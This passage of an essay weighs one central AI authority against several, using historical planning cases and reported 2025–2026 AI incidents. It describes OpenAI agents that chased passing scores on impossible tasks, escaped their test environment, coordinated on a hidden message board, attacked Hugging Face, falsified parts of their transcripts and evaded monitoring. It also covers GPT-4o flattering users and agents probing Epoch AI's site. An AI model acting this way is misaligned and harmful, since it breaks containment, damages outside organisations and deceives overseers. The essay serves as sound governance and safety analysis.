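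China had evidence against its one-child policy long before ending it. From 1985 the government let couples in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province, have two children if they married late and spaced the births, and the county's population still grew more slowly than the country's. Nationally, births per woman had fallen below the replacement level of about 2.1 by the early 1990s, and the 2000 census implied a figure of only 1.22. Because the policy's fines gave families a reason to hide children, officials assumed the census figure was too low and adjusted it to about 1.8, discounting accurate evidence that the policy was no longer needed.

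Reversing the policy took a few months but did not undo its effects. Births rose briefly in 2016, but by 2023 they had fallen to about half that year's number. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, since fertility had already fallen steeply in the 1970s and has also dropped in neighbouring countries that never had such a policy.

### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile took over hundreds of firms after 1970 and asked Stafford Beer to help run them. Eden Medina's history, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), describes what Beer's team built between 1971 and 1973. A network of telex machines, which sent typed messages by wire, connected factories to the capital. A program called Cyberstride checked the factories' figures for unusual changes. The team also built an experimental simulator of the economy and a prototype control room, though the room never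 went into regular use.

Beer tried to protect local discretion. If a factory's figures looked wrong, the system was to warn the factory first. Its staff had a set time to solve the problem before the warning went up to the next level.

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike and threatened Chile's food supply. The government used the telex network to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks were still running. The network helped officials keep supplies moving, though the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

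Tucker (2020), in *A machine-learning software-systems approach to capture social, regulatory, governance, and climate problems*, writes that Cyberstride successfully managed the affairs of state in late 1972, but gives no data to support this. In Medina's account, people sending messages to one another helped far more during the strike than the software did.

The military coup of September 1973 ended Chile's Project Cybersyn before anyone could learn whether it improved planning. The 1972 truckers' strike shows that a centre can make good use of fast reports in an emergency, when the people sending them want it to succeed. Stafford Beer's system never ran for long with managers who stood to gain by sending misleading reports.

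### Scott on simplification

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments simplify society to make it "legible" to officials. They assign surnames, standardise measures and map fields, which makes people easier to tax and conscript. In Scott's account, problems begin when officials remake the world to fit this simplified picture.

James C. Scott's model case is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because uniform trees were easy to count and sell. The first generation grew well, but the next grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile. Scott also describes how Tanzania's government moved more than five million rural people into planned villages in the 1970s, away from land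 they knew how to farm.

Scott thought the worst disasters combined simplification with overconfident faith in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. He did not claim that every central scheme fails. Hayek argued that planners lack local knowledge, and Scott adds that officials destroy the arrangements that knowledge was about. An AI regulator could do this by making every developer use the one design its inspectors knew how to check. Inspection would become easier, but any flaw in that design would be in every developer's system.

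The economist Brad DeLong complained that Scott had largely rediscovered Hayek's ideas without giving him enough credit. The anthropologist Fernando Coronil objected that markets simplify people's lives too, and Scott said much the same of large-scale capitalism. A more serious problem is that Scott mostly chose examples of failure. Censuses and vaccination records also make society legible to the state, and they have saved many lives.

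### Smallpox, war production and Apollo

In 1966 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved a campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years. The campaign originally aimed to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population. That December an American doctor in Nigeria, William Foege, had too little vaccine to do this, so he traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them. His method stopped the disease with far fewer doses, and the campaign adopted it elsewhere. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and international commissions searched for remaining cases before the WHO declared success in 1980.

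The WHO's earlier campaign against malaria, begun in 1955, relied on spraying houses with insecticide according to detailed, uniform instructions. Mosquitoes became resistant, and the WHO abandoned the goal of early worldwide eradication in 1969. Rigid instructions were only part of the reason this campaign went worse than the one against smallpox. Smallpox was also an easier target, because no animal carries it and almost every patient has a visible rash.

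The WHO also had no power to command governments, so the smallpox campaign is better evidence for central coordination than for control by a single actor. American war production came closer to central command. The United States built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944. But in 1942 the armed forces ordered more than the economy could produce, as Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, economists at the War Production Board, showed. The army's head of supply scorned their analysis, but within months the military had cut its programme for 1943.

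During the Second World War, the US War Production Board came to focus on allocating three scarce metals, steel, copper and aluminium, and left many other decisions to private contractors. Even so, the economic historian Alexander Field has argued that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war. The Soviet Union also produced weapons in enormous numbers, so central direction may suit a war economy under very different kinds of government.

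The Apollo programme also had central leadership that could change its plans. President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a Moon landing within the decade, and the space agency NASA achieved it in July 1969. John Houbolt, an engineer several levels down, bypassed his superiors to argue for sending a small landing craft down from lunar orbit, and NASA adopted the idea in 1962. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew no crew for about 20 months, while Congress held hearings. Apollo's success did not make NASA permanently reliable. In 1986, seven astronauts died aboard the shuttle Challenger after managers overrode engineers' warnings about launching in the cold.

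All three successes had a measurable goal and left many decisions to people outside the centre. The Great Leap Forward also had measurable goals, but its results were easier to fake. Mao wanted China to double its steel output in 1958, and villagers melted down cooking pots in backyard furnaces to meet the target, though much of the metal was useless. China's harvest figures came from officials whose careers depended on them. In the successful programmes, air crews found out whether the aircraft flew, and foreign experts could look for smallpox patients.

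The successful programmes were also temporary. The War Production Board closed in 1945, and the smallpox campaign had little left to do once the disease was gone. Nobody can say when the work of governing AI would be finished, so an authority over it would have to remain correctable for much longer than these programmes did.

### Growth and famine under different governments

Results in individual cases depend heavily on who was in charge. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after it. In autocracies, particularly those with few constraints on the ruler, growth changed more than chance would explain, but they found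 no clear effect in democracies. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found in 2002 that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, with more extreme successes and failures. This does not show that autocracies do worse on average. Letting a single actor govern AI would be a similar gamble, and it could be taken only once.

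Some of the spread may be fictitious. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. At that rate, a country that grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because a free press reports hunger early and politicians who face elections have a reason to act on the reports. Independent India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's in 1943, while China had the worst in history. Meng and colleagues note that over 60 per cent of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in non-market economies. This is consistent with Sen's claim but does not separate the effect of elections from that of central planning.

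Olivier Rubin has challenged Sen with cases such as Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Sen's defenders can reply that these were not full famines or that the countries were not functioning democracies, but if they define those terms narrowly enough, no evidence could count against him. Democracies are also much better at correcting some errors than others. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more excess deaths every eight years than China had in its famine. Chronic hunger seldom makes headlines, so the press and voters put less pressure on the government to end it.

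### How far the past is a guide

Historians write more about disasters and triumphs than about programmes that achieved roughly half of what they promised, so well-known cases are a poor sample. The statistics are confounded, because autocracies are on average poorer than democracies, and poverty and war can cause both dictatorship and famine. Jones and Olken could treat the date of a leader's death as random, which researchers can't do with a country's form of government.

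No past central authority had advanced AI either. With satellite images and today's software, China's leaders could have estimated the 1959 harvest within weeks instead of relying on two-year-old figures. A quota based on that estimate would have left region A with enough to eat. Better data would have helped Peng less, because his listeners already had a warning and chose to reject it.

AI could also replace the officials every past ruler depended on. Soviet ministries ignored orders about software, and Chinese villagers and officials hid grain from the state. Such disobedience undermined some sensible plans, but it also reduced the harm done by some terrible ones. In the later stages of China's famine, officials sometimes let peasants eat unripe crops from the fields and trade food illegally, which Meng and colleagues credit with helping to keep people alive until the next harvest. AI administrators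 that carried out every order exactly would not have allowed this.

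## How quickly AI developers have found and corrected their own failures

An AI company that tests its own model has advantages that planners in Moscow and Beijing lacked. It holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can log what the model does and switch it off without persuading a ministry or an ally. If any single actor can find and correct mistakes in advanced AI quickly, such a company should be able to.

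Companies have a reason to be slow to correct failures, because they earn nothing from a model that is switched off while rivals keep working. A world authority might not face that pressure, so a company's long delay doesn't prove that a better-motivated actor with the same tools would have taken as long.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | Understood | Stopped | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
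| Update makes GPT-4o flatter its users | 24–25 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI staff | 27 April | 28–29 April | 29 April |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, in a later review | Mid-August | Over before OpenAI noticed | 10 September (government), 24 September (public) |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July | Attack over by 13 July, main model shut down by 25 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
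| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | Unclear | By 30 July | Tests halted by 31 August | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent gets online during training | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | About 20 September | About 20 September | 25 September |

Most of the OpenAI dates come from the company itself. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) and a later post by Anthropic.

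Counting from the first day of each event, OpenAI took three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face incident, and about eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. Anthropic's earliest case stayed out of the news for three to four months. All these delays are shorter than the delay model's limit of 5.8 months for an error that doubles every four months. If errors grew fifty times as fast, the limit would be three and a half days, and only the September incident would clearly meet it.

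Outsiders played a part in three of the five cases. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after widespread user complaints, though OpenAI staff were also monitoring the update. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, but only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review its old records.

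### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Some of the test tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

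In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task attacked internal software to try to get online. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board again, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a server, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline that day. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

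OpenAI therefore had evidence of the behaviour 55 days before it understood what its agents had done to Hugging Face. In early July, the leaders in charge of incidents either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered, although an OpenAI team had found it almost six weeks earlier. Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge can evidently arise even within a single company that owns all the relevant records.

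The agents moved much faster than the people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack from the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that an agent posted the first message on the main board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 were taking part in the attack. Altogether, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

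Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI wrote as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its infrastructure. While investigating, it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that the company had already cancelled two during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

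By then the attack had been over for a week, and nobody at OpenAI had deliberately ended it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it blocked the test within a day. Shutting down the models took longer. The company reported on 23 July that it had closed every job using the model family. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

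OpenAI also had a tool that might have caught the attack, the automatic review system from its commercial products, but had not applied it to the tests. When OpenAI ran the system on some of the agents' records after the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the company's monitoring of research had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and testing in which models used tools. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had the variety to respond, but little of it was effective.

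Even complete logs would have had weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that agents had successfully falsified. The records were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The investigators confirmed much of what the agents did but very little about how OpenAI responded. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the May warnings or the company's response, so the 55-day figure rests on OpenAI's own account. That account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company.

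### Three months to tell Australia

On 18 June, an OpenAI model looking for answers during a test reached non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, shows which steps in finding and correcting the failure took the most time.

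OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened. Almost four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there read the email the next day, told Australia's cyber security agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The public learned of the breach on about 24 September, 98 days after it happened.

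Detection accounts for more than half of this delay, but OpenAI chose to wait the four weeks before the email because it wanted to finish its investigation first. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also promised that OpenAI would tell affected organisations immediately in future.

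The Australian government was not especially quick either, taking 11 days after reading the email to ask its first question. When a regulator depends on companies to report their failures, the time it takes to read a report and decide what to do adds to the companies' own delay.

### What prompted the pauses

OpenAI stopped some research work immediately after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives the reasons for the pause as the attack and early evidence from an internal test that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to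 Astra* (2026). It said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

Anthropic disclosed its own breaches about a month before it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that post, it explained that it had halted its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

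OpenAI's next pause followed the incident of 20 September, when an agent in a training run gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI's dates support the first explanation. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. The disclosure came five days later, so it cannot have caused the pause, though it may have affected how OpenAI presented it.

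During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the weaknesses before restarting training. It claimed afterwards that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more skill.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed frontier training three weeks before announcing it on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not checked the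 repairs. OpenAI alone decided when to end the pause, and outsiders could not judge that decision until training had been running again for weeks.

The clearest case of a company acting on its own tests is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. But cancelling a release prevents only the harm that customers would have caused or suffered, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

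Governments did more to make these failures public than to stop them. Australia's prime minister made the Medicare breach public, and his ministers released OpenAI's email. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and asked a court to order changes to its testing, months after the company had stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Faults in execution and faults in the goal

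OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained, but it made an error of execution, and they attacked Hugging Face and entered a Medicare portal. Everyone who learned of the attacks agreed that they were bad, so once people understood what had happened, it was clear that OpenAI should stop it. The Anthropic cases and the September incident were also failures of containment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could solve the task, but they pursued a passing score, much as the laboratory in the safety-test example coached its model to raise its points. So a goal error in the agents led to an execution error by the company. OpenAI could recognise the agents' goal as wrong because its own goal was sound on this point.

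The GPT-4o case is the closest to a goal error by the company. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

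OpenAI's measurements could not reveal the update's sycophancy because they, too, favored answers that pleased users. The small number of users who tried the update liked it, and the company's other tests looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

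OpenAI corrected the error quickly once the update reached the public. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was easier than correcting most goal errors because ordinary users could recognise the flattery, they were free to complain in public, and OpenAI still had a working older version. An error that users enjoyed and did not notice might have lasted much longer.

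The rollback also left in place the larger goal of training models to please customers, and it did not settle whether a company should have that goal at all. OpenAI still described user feedback as often useful, and it promised to interpret that feedback better and to let testers' doubts block a launch.

A critic could find a goal error in the Hugging Face case too. Staff let the test continue on 27 June, and OpenAI restarted it two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. The dates alone don't show whether the company misjudged the danger, which would be a mistake of execution, or knew the danger and valued fast research too highly, which would be a goal error. California's lawsuit is closer to the second explanation, since it alleges, according to Inc. Russia, that OpenAI knew of possible threats and still failed to isolate its experimental systems properly. OpenAI denies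 systematically neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces such risks.

### Failures outside the public record

The five cases are a small, non-random sample. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026), and most of these episodes had not been public. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These totals measure different things, and many of the incidents may be trivial.

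The known delays probably understate how long detection takes, because the failures that take longest to find are the least likely to have been found yet. OpenAI is now reviewing tests dating back to November 2025. If it found a breach from that month in November 2026, detection would have taken a year, more than six times as long as in the Medicare case.

Better investigations would also take time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR wants outsiders to examine, including whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the company's remedies would deal with the cause. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI understood within a day of the 19 July alert that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but finding out why they behaved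 that way took much longer.

Most of these events happened in tests or training, where companies remove safeguards that their products have. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. The record may therefore exaggerate how often released products would do such things. Companies also have more control over their own tests than over what customers do.

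An incident in October 2026 shows how the developer's advantages shrink when someone else runs the agents. The research firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task involving Epoch AI's FrontierMath test and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for confidential information. Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it recorded 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to reach its private test records. When Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents got back to the real one.

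Trajectory Labs said that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently. The victim, the firm running the experiment and the developer of the model were three different organisations, so none of them could be expected to have both all the records and the means to stop the agents. An authority over advanced AI would face this arrangement far more often than the arrangement inside OpenAI's laboratory.

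Every developer in these cases also had rivals and worked among organisations it did not control. Hugging Face could announce the attack on 16 July without asking OpenAI, and Australia's prime minister could embarrass an American company without fearing for his job. Nobody has yet seen how quickly an AI developer would correct itself if the people it harmed needed its permission to speak.

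## One authority or several

Outsiders who needed nobody's permission to speak exposed several of the AI failures of 2025 and 2026, which is a reason to want more than one authority. The main argument for a single authority concerns failures in which one mistake or crime does irreparable damage before outsiders notice.

### Dangers that one actor could release

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are ones with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons have not been a black ball so far, partly because building them requires rare material and a large industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home by sending an electric current through metal between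 two sheets of glass.

He thinks civilisation could not survive such a discovery in what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". Police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy a city if they could. If one person in ten million would use the home-made bomb, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 such people, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight.

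Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world moves beyond its current limited policing and global governance. Much stronger policing might deal with a devastating bomb that people could make at home, while a weapon that rewarded whichever state struck first would require much stronger global governance. Bostrom warns that a tyrant could also use both, and he does not claim to know that a technology that would cause such devastation by default is possible.

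Advanced AI only partly fits his story. Training a leading model takes so many chips that few organisations can do it, so an authority would have few places to watch. Running a copy takes far fewer chips, so a stolen model would be closer to the home-made bomb.

Well-meaning actors can cause this kind of damage too. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Suppose releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and each developer who studies the question has a 16 per cent chance of concluding the opposite.

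| Who decides | Chance that the harmful release goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One developer | 16% |
| Any one of five developers | 58% |
| Any one of twenty developers | 97% |
| A majority of five developers | 3% |

One decision-maker is much safer here than five acting separately, but a majority vote is safer still, provided the voters make their mistakes independently. A body whose votes bind every developer is a single actor, because it has the final say, but it draws on five judgements. Vetoes have the opposite fault, because if any one of the five can block a model that would do good, there is a 58 per cent chance that somebody will.

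Racing gives developers a reason to take risks knowingly. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), they found that a disaster can become more likely when there are more teams and, to their surprise, when teams know how far the others have got. A developer with no competitors would not have this reason to skimp on safety.

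### When others can contain a mistake

Several actors make more mistakes than one, but they can also limit the damage from each other's mistakes. Suppose every actor has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a grave error. With five independent actors, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. If the other four contain nine errors in ten, for example by cutting off a faulty system before it spreads, the chance of an uncontained error falls to about 0.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single actor with nobody to contain its errors.

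| Arrangement | Chance of an uncontained grave error each year |
|---|---|
| One actor | 1% |
| Five actors, no containment | 4.9% |
| Five actors, nine errors in ten contained | 0.5% |
| The same five, racing | 1.0% |
| Five actors, eight errors in ten contained | 1.0% |
| Five actors whose errors all come from one shared flaw | 1% |

Having five actors is no longer an advantage if racing doubles each one's chance of error to 2 per cent, or if the actors contain a smaller share of errors. To match one actor, five actors have to contain at least four in five errors if they do not race, and nine in ten if they do.

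If all the danger comes from a fault in a model that all five actors build on, a common-cause failure, then five actors carry the same risk as one, because none of them is in a position to rescue the others. If only half of each actor's risk comes from the shared fault, the total is about 0.75 per cent, which is still better than with one actor. If the actors are also racing, the total rises to about 1.5 per cent.

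These percentages are invented, and the comparison is unfair to the single actor because it leaves out the inspectors that actor could employ. If they caught half of its errors, the single actor would match five actors that did not race. But it could dismiss its inspectors whenever it wanted, which it could not do with rivals. The calculation also counts a mistaken goal as an ordinary error, even though inspectors who shared that goal would not catch it.

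Containment is the most important variable, and it depends on the danger. Other firms can disconnect a faulty trading tool, but they can do very little once thieves have copied a model that helps people make weapons. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, the outsiders who noticed trouble were mostly users and victims, and seldom competing developers. A single developer would still have users and victims, so abolishing its rivals would not necessarily silence its critics. But it would remove the people best able to check technical claims, and customers could no longer switch to another developer.

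### One Western project or several

Some American proposals would merge the leading Western laboratories into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) compares such a merger with several competing Western projects. Neither arrangement would include China's laboratories.

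With no Western competitors, the project would have less reason to rush, though its own teams might still race each other. Forethought thinks this benefit could be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow down several separate projects. Competitors also sometimes compete on safety. They scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

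The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States is six months ahead, it can pause for up to six months before China catches up. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen that lead and allow a longer pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do so faster. A merged American project could also lose time to bureaucracy, or provoke China to blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it awkward to pause.

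Merging projects would also have mixed effects on security. Suppose thieves have a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing any given project's model weights. With five projects, they have about a 41 per cent chance of stealing at least one set. A merged project would have only one set to guard and more money to spend on security. But it would be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects foreign governments to attack it sooner and harder. Some of the risk also grows with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project might be no easier to protect than several small ones. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably protect weights better against minor thieves than against China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

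It is clearer that a merger would concentrate power. A merged project would control more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Forethought thinks all this would make a coup easier. A few insiders could make the AI secretly loyal to them, and there would be fewer outside experts to discover it.

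A merged project could have safeguards. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and a law could ban the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought objects that such rules would be matters of policy. A government can repeal a rule that makes it share, whereas a company that needs customers to survive has to sell them good products.

Forethought considers it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Its best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power. That guess could be wrong if several projects are impossible to secure, if regulation fails to slow them, or if China lacks the chips to respond. It also depends on Forethought's estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who put the chance much higher would worry less about a coup and more about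 the race.

Some of these assumptions looked weaker two years later. Forethought expected the American government to be able and willing to secure several projects. In December 2026, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from American companies. This is only a suspicion, but if it is well founded, it counts against having several poorly guarded projects. Congress had also passed no binding law to slow the race.

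The evidence on racing to be safer is mixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that a "Race to the Top" works through recruitment. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best available practices are still far too weak to justify the second race.

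Forethought's most useful conclusion may be that good and bad versions of either arrangement differ more than the two arrangements differ from each other. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly or an accountable public body, and several projects could work under sensible rules or useless ones. Forethought adds that both good versions depend on competent government, so a country that could not regulate five laboratories would probably also run a single one badly.

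### What Ostrom found about shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how people govern things together without a single authority over them. Many economists had assumed that users of a shared pasture or fishery would ruin it unless the state took charge or divided it into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom collected cases from many countries and found that some communities had managed shared resources for centuries without either solution.

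In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s they worked out a system. Each September they drew lots for named fishing sites, and every day each boat moved one site east. From January they moved west. Everyone got a turn at the good sites, and cheating was easy to spot without an inspector, because the cheat would be sitting where somebody else had the right to fish that morning.

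Other communities failed, including one near Bodrum, also in Turkey, where small boats, trawlers and charter crews competed for the same fish and never agreed on rules. Ostrom compared such cases and identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. It was clear who could use the resource, and the rules suited local conditions. Users could change the rules, and monitors answered to the users. Penalties started small and rose with repeated offences. Disputes were easy to settle, and governments respected the users' right to organise. In larger systems, small groups worked within bigger ones.

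That last feature leads to polycentric governance, in which several partly independent authorities have overlapping responsibilities. Ostrom had found it in American policing in the 1970s. Small and medium-sized departments usually served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones served similar areas, while crime laboratories benefited from being large. A city could therefore have many police departments that share one laboratory. Polycentric systems can also rely on central institutions. Water users near Los Angeles saved their shrinking groundwater partly by suing one another, and needed state courts to make the settlements binding.

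Ostrom carefully limited the scope of her findings. Her book covers resources that each lay within a single country and had between 50 and 15,000 users, most of whom depended heavily on them. She studied users who could seriously harm one another, but excluded cases in which they could do major harm to outsiders. AI developers resemble the fishers because there are few of them and they deal with one another year after year. But most of the people whom a dangerous model could hurt have no part in making the developers' rules, and the technology changes too fast for customs to settle.

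The model fits even less well when one defector can spread a danger worldwide. Small first penalties make sense when the community can survive a first offence. Partial success also helps in climate policy, to which Ostrom later applied her ideas, because emissions fall by roughly the sum of everyone's cuts. But a safeguard against a self-spreading AI or an engineered disease is only as good as its weakest part. If 100 countries each have a 99 per cent chance of enforcing a ban this year, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

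A world authority would face the same odds if it merely replaced 100 governments with 100 regional offices. It could do better only if it moved inspectors to the weakest places, overruled officials who protected a local firm, or reduced the number of sites that could cause the disaster. A treaty could do some of this, but only with the consent of the country with the problem.

### A central limit with local rule elsewhere

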